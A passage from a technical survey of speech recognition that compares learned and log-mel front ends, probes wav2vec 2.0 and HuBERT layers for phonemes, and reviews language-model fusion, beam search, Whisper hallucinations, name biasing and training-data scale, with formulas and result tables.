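Some networks don't closely reproduce the spacing either. wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook network that learns from recordings without transcripts, first passes raw samples through seven convolutional layers. For *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023) put most of this front end into an ordinary recogniser and trained the whole system from scratch on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They compared it with log-mel features and a simpler, two-layer learned front end. On LibriSpeech other, the WER was 7.5% with the wav2vec front end, 7.2% with log-mel features and 7.6% with the two-layer front end.

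The two learned front ends had the same training data and almost the same accuracy, but their filters were different. The simpler one learned a spacing much like that of gammatones. In the wav2vec front end, the first-layer filters were wider and spaced roughly evenly in hertz, and almost a quarter of them responded most strongly at the very bottom or top of the frequency range. The result was nearly the same when training started from filters already trained on recordings without transcripts, so the difference seems to come from the design of the layers rather than the training task.

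Later layers can make up for an unusual first layer. When Vieting and colleagues fed pure tones into the complete wav2vec front end, its response was less evenly spaced than that of the first layer. They also cite earlier work in which the outputs from the third layer onwards correlated strongly with mel features. The network evidently kept much of the information that a log-mel spectrogram contains, although it extracted that information differently.

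*Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals* (2019) describes filters that departed more clearly from the frequency spacing of human hearing. They were only 50 samples long, about 3 milliseconds, which is too short to separate frequencies much closer together than 320 hertz. Yet the system beat one with conventional filter-bank features on recordings of meetings. This is a counterexample to the claim that a good recogniser must first divide up frequencies as the ear does. It leaves open whether the layers above the filters recovered the finer divisions.

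To test which filters the network relied on, Vieting and colleagues sorted the 150 filters of the simpler front end by how sharply each picked out a band, then set some to zero while the recogniser was running. Removing the 20 least selective filters changed the WER by less than 0.1 points, but removing just the five sharpest clearly raised it. So the network used its narrow bands and made little use of many of the shapeless filters. This is better evidence than the filters' shapes alone, although it comes from one network.

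### Phonemes in the inner layers

A phoneme has no simple shape that a researcher could recognise in a list of weights. The usual tool for finding it is a probe, a simple program that learns to predict phonemes from a finished network's inner vectors. If h<sub>t</sub> is the vector that some layer produces at time t, a simple probe estimates

$$P(\text{phoneme } k \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot h_t + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j \cdot h_t + b_j)}$$

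Training the probe changes only v and b, using recordings whose phonemes are known. If the probe then correctly identifies the phonemes in new recordings, the layer contains information about phonemes in a form that is easy to read out.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with that of the same classifier given only the log-mel features, which would also get many phonemes right. A larger probe's accuracy is harder to interpret, since the probe can do some of the recognising itself. Probes also test only for the categories researchers choose. A probe with 39 possible answers will assign every vector to one of 39 phonemes, even if the network divides speech into 200 units of its own. The main limit remains that a network may not use everything it encodes. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) notes that self-supervised networks can also encode the speaker's identity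 and mood and the recording channel, none of which appears in a transcript.

Researchers have applied such tests mainly to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, because the main training of both models uses no text or phoneme labels. wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches of its own intermediate vectors and learns to distinguish the right content for each gap from decoys. HuBERT learns to predict which group each hidden frame belongs to. An automatic procedure groups similar frames, first using MFCCs and later using HuBERT's own intermediate vectors. HuBERT's first round of training therefore depends on the engineered front end, but nobody supplies a list of speech sounds.

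Phoneme information is strongest in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0. In a study described in the 2022 review, researchers trained a phoneme classifier on each of the network's 24 layers, and layers 10 to 21 gave the lowest error rates. The early layers mainly encode acoustic detail, while the middle layers also contain the most information about which word someone is saying. Phoneme information probably declines in the last layers because of the training task, which requires them to identify hidden sound using more than the phoneme alone.

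Other studies use measures that don't require training a classifier. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) and its successor, *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022), use canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of a layer's numbers and a weighted sum of something else, such as mel energies or phoneme labels, that rise and fall together as closely as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of sums. A perfect match scores 1. The 2022 study also checks whether layers that score highly for phonemes or words do better on practical tasks that should require that information. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) instead uses about 187,000 examples to measure how much a vector reveals about which of 39 phonemes is being spoken.

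The layer at which the information appears depends on the training. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) scores each layer for information about phonemes, words and speakers, and attributes the difference between the two networks to HuBERT's repeated regrouping of the frames. If a change in the training schedule can move phoneme information to a different layer, the task does not require that information to be in a particular layer.

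The blogger lydianottingham goes further, writing that wav2vec 2.0's inner representations "correspond to human phonemes". The layer studies support only the weaker claim that researchers can recover phonemes, along with much else, from those representations. Unlike the pipeline's decoder, a network's later layers don't depend on phoneme scores. They may use the part of each vector that identifies the phoneme, some other part, or both.

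Deciding between these possibilities would require an intervention like the one on the filters. A researcher could remove the part of the vectors that separates "b" from "d" and check whether the recogniser starts to confuse "bay" with "day". If it did, and other words were unaffected, the network would be using something close to a phoneme. Layer scores alone cannot show this, so it remains uncertain whether the networks relearned the pipeline's phoneme scores or only kept the information needed to compute them. Chan and colleagues found that phoneme labels did not improve their network, which is consistent with either.

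### Why most recognisers still use log-mel input

Ten years after networks first succeeded with raw samples, most leading recognisers still start from a log-mel spectrogram or something very similar. Whisper takes 80 mel bands per frame, and its Large v3 takes 128, as does Qwen3-ASR. Unlike the dictionary and the HMM, this engineered step has survived nearly everywhere, which could mean that networks need it.

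The direct comparisons suggest otherwise. All the learned front ends in the table started at random values, except Google's.

| Training speech | Test | Hand-designed features | Learned front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours, 2015 | English test set | 22.1% (MFCCs) | 23.4% |
| About 80 hours, 2018 | Newspaper sentences read aloud | 6.6% | 5.7% to 6.3% |
| 311 hours, 2025 | Telephone calls | 11.2% | 11.3% |
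| 960 hours, 2023 | LibriSpeech other | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 960 hours, 2025 | LibriSpeech other | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| About 2,000 hours, 2015 | Google voice search, clean | 14.0% | 13.7% |

The differences are small and vary in direction. They have no simple relationship to the amount of training speech, so the details of each system probably matter more.

On telephone speech, Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, at first got an error rate of 12.4% with learned features and 11.5% with log-mel. The learned version fitted its training recordings too closely and did worse on new ones. Playing the training speech faster or slower, without changing its pitch, and improving how the system hid parts of the sound lowered its error rate to 11.3%, against 11.2% for the best log-mel system. The log-mel front end acts as an inductive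 bias that rules out many ways of misreading a small training set, and more varied training examples can do the same.

Part of its advantage comes from other methods that engineers designed to work with it. SpecAugment, for example, is easy to apply to a spectrogram, where neighbouring frequencies sit side by side. Learned filters come in no particular order, so neighbouring outputs may be unrelated. Vieting and colleagues solved this by hiding frequencies before the sound reached the filters.

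A second study by the group removed as much of the old design as it could. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, built a front end from a bank of random filters and six layers of a kind common in image recognition, without a logarithm or any other imitation of hearing. This is the 5.9% system in the last LibriSpeech comparison. Starting the filters as gammatones instead made no difference on the test sets, and neither did replacing them with a plain Fourier spectrum. The mel scale and the logarithm together were therefore worth about 0.3 percentage points. (The recogniser still learned to output phonemes, with a dictionary to turn them into words, so only its front end was generic.)

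The learned front end also made training take 57% longer. Its first layer produced 1,600 outputs per second from each filter, while a log-mel front end produces 100 from each band. A smaller version added only 6% to the training time but scored 6.2%. Engineers who switched would train for longer and get slightly worse results, which is enough to explain why log-mel input is still used, even if recognisers can work without it. Hermansky similarly defends built-in features because they save a system from relearning the same knowledge for every new task.

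Hermansky also gives the main objection, that whatever the features leave out can't be recovered later. This usually does little harm with one microphone, but it matters with several. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and these differences show where the speaker is, but band energies discard them. In Weiss's noisy tests with eight microphones, the network with raw samples had a WER of 21.1%, compared with 22.0% for log-mel input and the same number of filters. It also beat a conventional method that used the true delays to line up the microphone signals, which scored 22.4%.

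The front end still in use is also simpler than the old pipeline's. It omits the cosine transform and often the hand-calculated rates of change, and it uses more bands, which leaves more detail for the network to process. Even the mel scale, which sets the spacing of the bands, rests on weak evidence. In the LEAF paper, Zeghidour and colleagues point out that researchers have revised the scale several times and could not replicate the listening experiments behind it.

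## What became of the dictionary, the language model and the search?

The later parts of the pipeline are easier to test than the features and phoneme scores. Engineers can build a recogniser without a dictionary, a separate language model or a wide search, then add the missing part back and compare the number of errors.

### Spelling without a dictionary

End-to-end networks usually output letters or word pieces, which are common strings of letters such as "orches" and "tras". A program picks the pieces by counting strings in text, so they contain no information about pronunciation. The network has to learn from transcribed recordings how spelling relates to sound.

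Sample transcripts in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) show this learning at several stages. The network had already trained on untranscribed audiobooks, and it wrote letters without a dictionary or language model to correct them. One reader said "I'm Mister Christopher from London". After ten minutes of transcribed speech, the network wrote the last three words as "crestifer frome lunden". After an hour it wrote "cristiffher from lounden", after ten hours "chrystepher from london", and after 100 hours it got the whole sentence right. It seems to have learned first which letters usually stand for which sounds, and only later how to spell particular words. Rarer words took longer, and "nutty" was still "nuttie" after 960 hours. No version transcribed an Italian sentence correctly.

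Google researchers compared phonemes and letters directly in *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017). They report that, on voice search, attention networks that output letters made fewer errors than networks that output phonemes and needed a dictionary to form words. In the 2025 comparison from Aachen, a hybrid system that used phonemes almost tied with an attention network that didn't, although the two also differed in other ways.

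The choice of word pieces does affect the error rate. In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) joined a speech encoder to an LLM with 1.5 billion parameters. The WER was 6.0% with 10,000 pieces chosen for speech recognition and 6.6% with the LLM's own 150,000 pieces, only about a quarter of which occurred in the training transcripts.

The dictionary is therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim that every good recogniser must contain the pipeline's parts. A network has to connect sounds with spellings, but it doesn't need a list of words with a phoneme string for each.

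### The language model inside the network

A network trained on transcripts also learns which words tend to follow which. Researchers call this its internal language model. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that nobody can calculate it exactly, but that removing the sound gives an approximation. In a transducer, this means setting f, the output of the network that reads the sound, to zero and keeping only g, the output of the prediction network. Leaving out the blank as well gives

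$$P_{\text{ILM}}(k \mid u) = \frac{\exp(g_u^k)}{\sum_{k' \neq \text{blank}} \exp(g_u^{k'})}$$

For an attention decoder, researchers replace the summary of the sound with zeros. According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), this is reasonable because the encoder's outputs usually average about zero, so zeros represent average sound. The paper warns that the estimate becomes unreliable for speech unlike the training recordings.

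A transducer contains something close to the pipeline's language model by design, because Graves gave the text its own network. In an attention decoder, researchers can estimate the probabilities that depend only on earlier words by cutting off the sound. But the decoder doesn't calculate these probabilities separately in normal use, so the estimate is weak evidence that it needs them.

A CTC network is a harder case for the content claim, since its choice at one frame cannot depend on the letters it outputs at others. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested a wav2vec 2.0 network with CTC and no language model. Its WER on LibriSpeech clean was 1.8%, compared with 2.3% for Aachen's 2019 hybrid, which had a large neural language model. The CTC network's encoder may still have learned something about word order, because it processes the whole recording.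 The same network scored 32.2% on sentences that Americans had recorded on their phones, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which contains an LLM, scored 4.7%. Much of that gap probably comes from training data, since the CTC network was trained on transcripts only from LibriSpeech.

### Adding an outside language model

Transcribed speech is scarce compared with text, so engineers often train a second language model on text alone and add its score while the recogniser is running. This is shallow fusion:

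$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \left[ \log P(W \mid X) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(W) \right]$$

The weight λ sets how much the outside model counts, and engineers choose it by trial, as they did in the pipeline.

A doctor dictating a report on the bowel might say "ileum" (part of the intestine), which sounds the same as "ilium" (a hip bone). The recogniser gives "ilium" a probability of 0.7 and "ileum" 0.2. A language model trained on bowel reports gives "ilium" 0.001 and "ileum" 0.03. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are 0.7 × √0.001 = 0.022 for "ilium" and 0.2 × √0.03 = 0.035 for "ileum", so the system correctly writes "ileum".

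The formula has a flaw, which *Internal Language Model Estimation based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out. The pipeline multiplied P(W) by P(X|W), which contains no opinion about which words are likely. An end-to-end network supplies P(W|X), which already includes its internal language model, so the system counts word probabilities twice. A common correction subtracts the internal model:

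$$\log P(W \mid X) - \mu \log P_{\text{ILM}}(W) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(W)$$

The hybrid system used the same idea when it divided each state's probability by how common the state was. Here engineers use Bayes' rule to recover one of the pipeline's quantities from a network that was not trained to produce it.

In *Pushing the Limits of Beam Search Decoding for Transducer-based ASR models*, Grigoryan, Bataev and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of fusing a 6-gram language model of word pieces with transducers that have Conformer-type encoders. The table gives word error rates with and without the language model, for greedy decoding, which follows a single transcript, and for beam search with a beam of six.

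| Training speech | Test | Greedy | Beam | Greedy with 6-gram | Beam with 6-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | Financial speech | 14.65% | 14.57% | 13.14% | 11.43% |
| 24,000 hours | Financial speech | 5.45% | 5.66% | 5.04% | 4.39% |
| 24,000 hours | Requests to a home assistant | 22.87% | 22.38% | 20.53% | 18.80% |
| 24,000 hours | European Parliament | 10.13% | 10.01% | 10.03% | 9.64% |

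A recogniser with 24,000 hours of training still made nearly a fifth fewer errors on financial speech when paired with a language model built using a method from the 1980s. The gain was much smaller on parliamentary speech, which was already part of the recogniser's training. The language models were trained on text from the same collections as the tests, so an engineer can expect similar gains with good text on the right subject. General text would probably help less.

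Schmitt and colleagues compared building an LLM into the recogniser with fusion, the older arrangement, which keeps the LLM separate and adds its score to a CTC network's. They used one type of encoder, one family of LLMs and 25,000 hours of speech. Fusion still did better on familiar speech, with a WER of 5.7%, against 6.1% for the largest system with a built-in LLM. The built-in version did better on average on the recordings of the Open ASR Leaderboard, with most of its advantage on kinds of speech that were missing from its training.

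The general LLM also had to be trained on speech transcripts before it could predict them better than a specialised model. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. On the test transcripts, the LLM, which had 7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 131, while a small model trained only on speech transcripts had 73. After two passes through the small model's training transcripts, the LLM had learned how transcripts are written, and its perplexity fell to 45.

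Building an LLM into a recogniser does not transfer everything the LLM has learned. *Listen to the Latents* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied recognisers that keep their original LLM intact underneath a small set of added weights. It used the original LLM again during recognition, but only on word pieces where the recogniser's internal vectors resembled those typical of names. This produced fewer errors on names than ordinary beam search, at about the same WER. Using the LLM on every piece is riskier, because it has no access to the sound and may favour a likely word that nobody said.

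### How much does search still contribute?

Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at every step and never revises an earlier choice. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) defines it as beam search with a beam of one. The pipeline could hardly have used greedy decoding, because its acoustic scores were often ambiguous and the dictionary and language model had to correct them.

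For many networks, greedy decoding is nearly enough. In Grigoryan and colleagues' tests without an outside language model, a beam of six never lowered the WER by more than half a point, and once raised it slightly. The beam helped more when combined with a 6-gram model. On financial speech, this combination lowered the 24,000-hour system's WER to 4.39%, from 5.04% with greedy decoding. Search helps when two models can score a transcript differently, because a transcript that scores poorly under one may score well under the other a few words later.

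Wider beams can also increase errors. With Schmitt and colleagues' smallest built-in LLM, the WER was 7.4% with greedy decoding, 6.8% with a beam of four and 6.9% with a beam of 32. When they also divided each transcript's score by its length, the widest beam gave 7.7%, worse than greedy decoding. *Seewo's Submission to MLC-SLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another LLM-based system, where the error rate rose from 13.6% to 16.4% as the beam grew from eight to fifteen, with some random sampling mixed in. In the old business-news recogniser, a wide beam always helped because the main danger was discarding the right answer. In these networks, a more thorough search seems to find wrong transcripts that the model scores above the right one.

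Hsu and colleagues estimate that beam search also takes about five times as much computing as greedy decoding. Grigoryan and colleagues reduced the slowdown to below 20% for large batches of recordings, partly by storing competing transcripts as a tree that keeps shared beginnings only once. Lattices saved space in a similar way.

Full transducer graphs are now used mainly in hybrid systems built with Kaldi and in tools based on it, such as the aligner that timed the words for Qwen3-ASR. Repeated passes are still common in attempts to turn brain signals into speech. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) describes a system in which a network outputs phonemes, a beam search uses an n-gram model, a second pass uses a larger n-gram model and an LLM does the final scoring. Presumably this field still needs these components because it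 has so few recordings. If so, a recogniser's need for them depends on the amount of training data rather than on the task of recognising speech.

### Text that nobody said

An attention decoder does not have to match every word to a stretch of sound, as the pipeline did, so it can keep producing plausible text after the speaker has stopped. Researchers call this hallucination.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for such text in OpenAI's Whisper service. They cut recorded interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds. They ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they used a program to pick out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the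 speaker had said. People then checked those segments.

They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One person had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. Several ended by thanking viewers for watching, which suggests that Whisper had learned from video captions. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and it was higher in segments with longer pauses.

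The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. But when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only twelve still produced invented text. Six other speech services, including two from Google, invented nothing on the same segments. That comparison favours Whisper's competitors, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed.

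Later tests use recordings without speech, where the rates are far higher. Whisper Large v3 produced text for 87% of them in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of 25% to 36% on noise files for four LLM-based recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR. The two studies used different sounds, so their figures don't show which system is safer.

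On Indian-accented English, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper Large v3 inserted extra words at a rate of 9.6%, against less than 3.1% for all five recognisers with LLM decoders. When parts of the recordings were blank, Whisper often repeated the same phrase, and the LLM decoders inserted 38 times fewer words. The exceptions were LLM systems whose encoders compressed the sound heavily, which also got stuck repeating phrases. These results do not fit well with the idea that a strong language model causes insertions by overriding the sound. How much of the sound reaches the decoder may matter more than how much the decoder knows about language.

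Schmitt and colleagues restored a rule about alignment by making their smallest built-in LLM share its decisions with a CTC network, which must output letters in the order of the audio frames. Extra words fell from 1.6% to 1.2% of all words, and missing words fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. The gain nearly disappeared with the largest LLM, so a better decoder can apparently learn much of what the rule enforces.

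A simpler fix is to put a separate speech detector in front of the recogniser, so that silence never reaches it. This brings back a weakness of early rule-based systems, where one part could throw away what another needed. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper on recordings of 107 people reading a passage, first normally and then in a whisper. With the detector, the WER was 1.0% on normal speech but 42.9% on whispered speech, because the detector mistook much of the whispering for silence. Without it, the WER on whispered speech was 11.5%.

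### Names and contextual biasing

An engineer could teach a pipeline a new name by adding its spelling and phonemes to the dictionary and giving it a probability in the language model. An end-to-end network has no dictionary to add to. It can in principle spell any name, even one missing from a pipeline's dictionary, but it often produces a more familiar spelling instead.

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked people from varied language backgrounds in the United States to say street names. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft, which had an average transcription error rate of 44%. When they used the transcripts to find places on a map, the errors in distance were twice as large for people whose main language was not English.

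Mansoor and colleagues got much better results for names in dictated messages. Eleven current systems wrote between 81% and 95% of the name words correctly, and for most systems the gap between names and other words was small enough to be chance. But all the messages came from one speaker, there were only 183 name words, and some were as common as "Maria". A street name said on its own is harder because the recogniser gets no help from the rest of a sentence. Neither study included an old pipeline, so we can't tell from them whether the networks are worse at names than the old pipelines were.

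Engineers now often supply names through contextual biasing. The user or an app provides a list of expected words, such as the contacts on a phone or the drugs a clinic prescribes, and the decoder adds a bonus to any partial transcript that matches an entry. *FlexCTC* (2025) describes a system that combines such a list with an outside language model. Using both with beam search cut the WER by 10.5% on medical recordings and 8.5% on company earnings calls, compared with greedy decoding without them. The F-score for the listed phrases, which falls when the system misses a phrase or writes one that nobody said, rose by 18.7 and 10.4 points respectively.

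With greedy decoding, the same additions cut the WER by less than 2%. An example from Hsu and colleagues, the name "Karolyi", suggests why. The name is split into three word pieces, and "Car" is a plausible alternative to the first, "Kar". A greedy decoder that picks "Car" cannot change its choice when it reaches the rest of the name, whereas beam search keeps both options.

Biasing brings back outside knowledge about particular words and makes search important again. It restores only part of the dictionary, because the list usually contains just spellings, and the network infers how the words are likely to sound.

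### Can better training replace these repairs?

Advocates of general learning can reply that invented text and misspelled names are faults of particular training sets, and several experiments support this view. Zhou and colleagues synthesised varied pronunciations of street names, then trained recognisers further on fewer than 1,000 of these recordings. For people whose main language was not English, accuracy rose by nearly 60% relative to the original models. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that further training removed over 80% of the text Whisper invented for recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. The system in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, trained to recognise when a signal is uncertain, wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise files.

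More training of the usual kind has been less dependable. Whisper Large v3 was trained on about five million hours of speech, yet on Indian-accented English it inserted six times as many extra words as the medium-sized Whisper. Faults can also spread, because developers train new recognisers on the output of old ones. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) gives Distil-Whisper as an example of a model trained on Whisper's transcripts, but *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

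The successful repairs relied on training designed by people who knew what was going wrong, and some also added a rule. The retrained model in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) invented no harmful text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, but it still repeated itself on ten of them. Deleting every word piece shorter than 50 milliseconds solved this. The HMMs in the pipeline had always imposed a similar rule, a minimum length for every phoneme.

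## How much data and computing replaced the engineering?

A network without a dictionary or an HMM has to learn from recordings and text what those components would have supplied. If it needs an enormous amount of both, its builders may only have replaced one large effort with another. Long before end-to-end networks worked well, Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, tried to estimate how much speech a recogniser would need to match a person.

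Moore took his figures from Lori Lamel and colleagues, who had trained pipelines for news broadcasts on different amounts of speech. The WER was 20.7% with 33 hours of transcribed speech and 18.0% with 123 hours. When Moore plotted such results against the logarithm of the hours, they lay close to a straight line. Each doubling of the data lowered the WER by about the same amount, roughly 1.4 percentage points between those two results. By extending the lines, he estimated that a recogniser trained on 10,000 hours, about what he thought a ten-year-old has heard, would still have a WER between 10% and 20%. Almost error-free recognition would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more speech would not be enough, and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour.

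Developers have since done both. Whisper Large v3 and Qwen3-ASR each trained on millions of hours, yet both had average error rates above 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Moore's straight line would eventually predict error rates below zero, so it could not have continued for ever. Better methods reduced errors more than his lines allowed for. With the same 960 hours of training speech, the WER on LibriSpeech other fell from about 23% for a Gaussian pipeline to 4.3% for a transducer with a Conformer encoder. At 1.4 points per doubling of the data, that reduction would have taken roughly 10,000 times as much speech. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from news broadcasts and LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks.

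### From hundreds of hours to tens of millions

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system for more than 1,600 languages and compares the system's training data with that of Whisper and Google's Universal Speech Model (USM). *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from iFlytek, and *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), from a team that built on a Tencent language model, describe two Chinese systems from late 2026.

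| System | Year | Hours with transcripts | Hours without transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisers trained on Switchboard | 1990s to 2013 | About 300 | None |
| Deep Speech 2 (English) | 2015 | 12,000 | None |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 2020 | Up to 960 | 53,200 |
| Whisper | 2022 | 680,000 | None |
| Google USM | 2023 | 90,000 | 12 million |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2023 | About 5 million | None |
| Omnilingual ASR | 2025 | About 120,000 | 4.3 million |
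| Qwen3-ASR (encoder) | January 2026 | About 40 million, by machine | None reported |
| Spark-Audio 1.0 | October 2026 | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Hy ASR 3.0 | November 2026 | Tens of millions, by machine | Tens of millions |

The largest figure is about 130,000 times the first. The totals are not strictly comparable because developers count different stages of training, as *ConvexLLM* (2026) notes beside its list of audio models.

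People typed the Switchboard transcripts, but machines transcribed the 40 million hours of speech that *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* calls "pseudo-labeled" training data. The Hy ASR team had several recognisers transcribe each recording, combined their outputs by a vote and discarded the unreliable results. Human transcription has therefore replaced engineering on a far smaller scale than these totals suggest. Some human work still contributes indirectly, because the older recognisers that wrote the transcripts had learned from ones typed by people.

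The amount of data alone also seems to matter less than it did. When the Hy ASR team balanced the subjects in its data and removed repetitive material, a model trained on half the hours did better than one trained on all of them. iFlytek's team reports using about a tenth as much audio as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, a model of similar size, and getting comparable results. That would mean the Alibaba model was trained on well over 100 million hours of audio.

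### What a child hears

Whisper was originally trained on 680,000 hours of audio, or about 78 years of continuous sound. Children learn to understand speech from far less. Moore cites a study of 42 American families in which children heard between 3 million and 11 million words a year, depending largely on their parents' work, which is roughly 400 to 1,500 hours at 120 words a minute. He estimates that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000. The figures for adults are rough because he had to guess how much of the day people spend in conversation.

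On these estimates, Whisper was trained on 68 times as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard, and the Qwen3-ASR encoder on 4,000 times as much. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports a test in which a version of Whisper, trained on over 500 years of speech, outperformed human listeners. Eleanor Chodroff, one of the researchers, pointed out that people reach the same level in a few years.

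Comparing Whisper with children is unfair in both directions. Children get no transcripts, and they have to work out what words mean while learning to recognise them. But most children learn only one or two languages, while Whisper learned 99. Children can also see what people are talking about, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution.

LibriSpeech's 960 hours of speech, about as much as a two-year-old has heard, are enough for a network to transcribe careful reading with few errors. They were also enough for networks to catch up with the pipeline on LibriSpeech. But the wav2vec 2.0 network whose only transcripts came from LibriSpeech got nearly a third of the words wrong on sentences recorded on phones. Most of the training hours beyond those 960 probably go towards coping with other voices, microphones and subjects, which children learn to do from much less speech.

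### When transcripts are scarce

The engineered parts helped more when there was less transcribed speech. Lüscher and colleagues trained basic versions of their two systems on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and again on all 960. On LibriSpeech other, the hybrid's WER fell from 18.6% with 100 hours to 10.0% with 960, while the attention network's fell from 40.8% to 15.4%. The hybrid needed much less speech to reach a useful level, presumably because its dictionary and phoneme list supplied knowledge that the network had to learn from examples. But the comparison exaggerates the value of those two parts, because the hybrid also had an n-gram language model and the network had no outside language model.

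Later training methods made up for the missing knowledge without adding a dictionary. In self-training, a network first learns from the 100 transcribed hours, then transcribes other recordings and learns from the more reliable transcripts. *wav2vec 2.0* lists several such methods alongside its own, which uses self-supervised learning.

| Training method, with 100 transcribed hours | Untranscribed hours | Language model | WER on LibriSpeech other |
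|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network, 2019 | None | None | 40.8% |
| Hybrid, 2019 | None | n-gram | 18.6% |
| Network with added synthetic speech | None | Neural | 13.5% |
| Self-training ("noisy student") | 860 | Neural | 8.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, smaller version | 960 | None | 13.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, larger version | 960 | None | 9.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, larger version | 53,200 | None | 6.3% |

Every wav2vec network in the table beat the hybrid, even without a language model. The networks also learned from at least 860 hours of untranscribed audio that the hybrid did not use. The table shows that untranscribed speech can replace a dictionary, but not that networks use such speech better than a modern hybrid would, since a hybrid could also have learned from it through self-training.

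### Ten minutes of transcripts

In its first stage of training, wav2vec 2.0 turns the sound into one vector every 20 milliseconds and hides about half of them, in stretches that last 0.3 seconds on average. It also converts each vector into one of up to 102,400 codes, which it learns as training goes on. For each hidden moment t, a transformer uses the surrounding sound to produce a vector c<sub>t</sub>, which should resemble the correct code q<sub>t</sub> more than it resembles 100 decoys:

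$$L_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\text{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

The sum covers the correct code and the decoys. The similarity, sim, runs from −1 to 1, and κ is 0.1. If the correct code has a similarity of 0.8 and each of the 100 decoys has a similarity of 0.3, the correct code contributes e<sup>8</sup>, or 2,981, to the sum, and the decoys contribute 100 × e<sup>3</sup>, or 2,009. The network gives the right answer a probability of 0.60, compared with about 0.01 for a random guess, and the loss is 0.52. The decoys come from other hidden moments in the same recording, so recognising the speaker or the microphone helps little, and the network has to learn how speech sounds follow one another.

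The second stage adds a single layer that outputs letters and trains it with CTC on transcribed speech, later adjusting the transformer as well. The smallest set of transcribed speech had 48 recordings, ten minutes in total. With that set and a first stage on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, the network had a WER of 4.8% on LibriSpeech clean and 8.2% on LibriSpeech other. Aachen's hybrid, trained on 960 transcribed hours and used with an n-gram model, had a WER of 10.0% on LibriSpeech other.

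Those results depend on a large transformer language model. Without one, the network got about two words in five wrong.

| Transcribed speech | No language model | n-gram model | Transformer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38.7% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 20.3% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 10.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 hours | 6.3% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

All these figures are for LibriSpeech other. Most of the errors in the first cell are phonetic spellings, like the earlier "lunden" for "London". The language models came from the LibriSpeech text collection of about 800 million words. The ten minutes therefore provided mainly a rough link between sounds and letters, while knowledge of English words came from text. The pipeline divided the work similarly, using a separate language model to supply what the acoustic side lacked.

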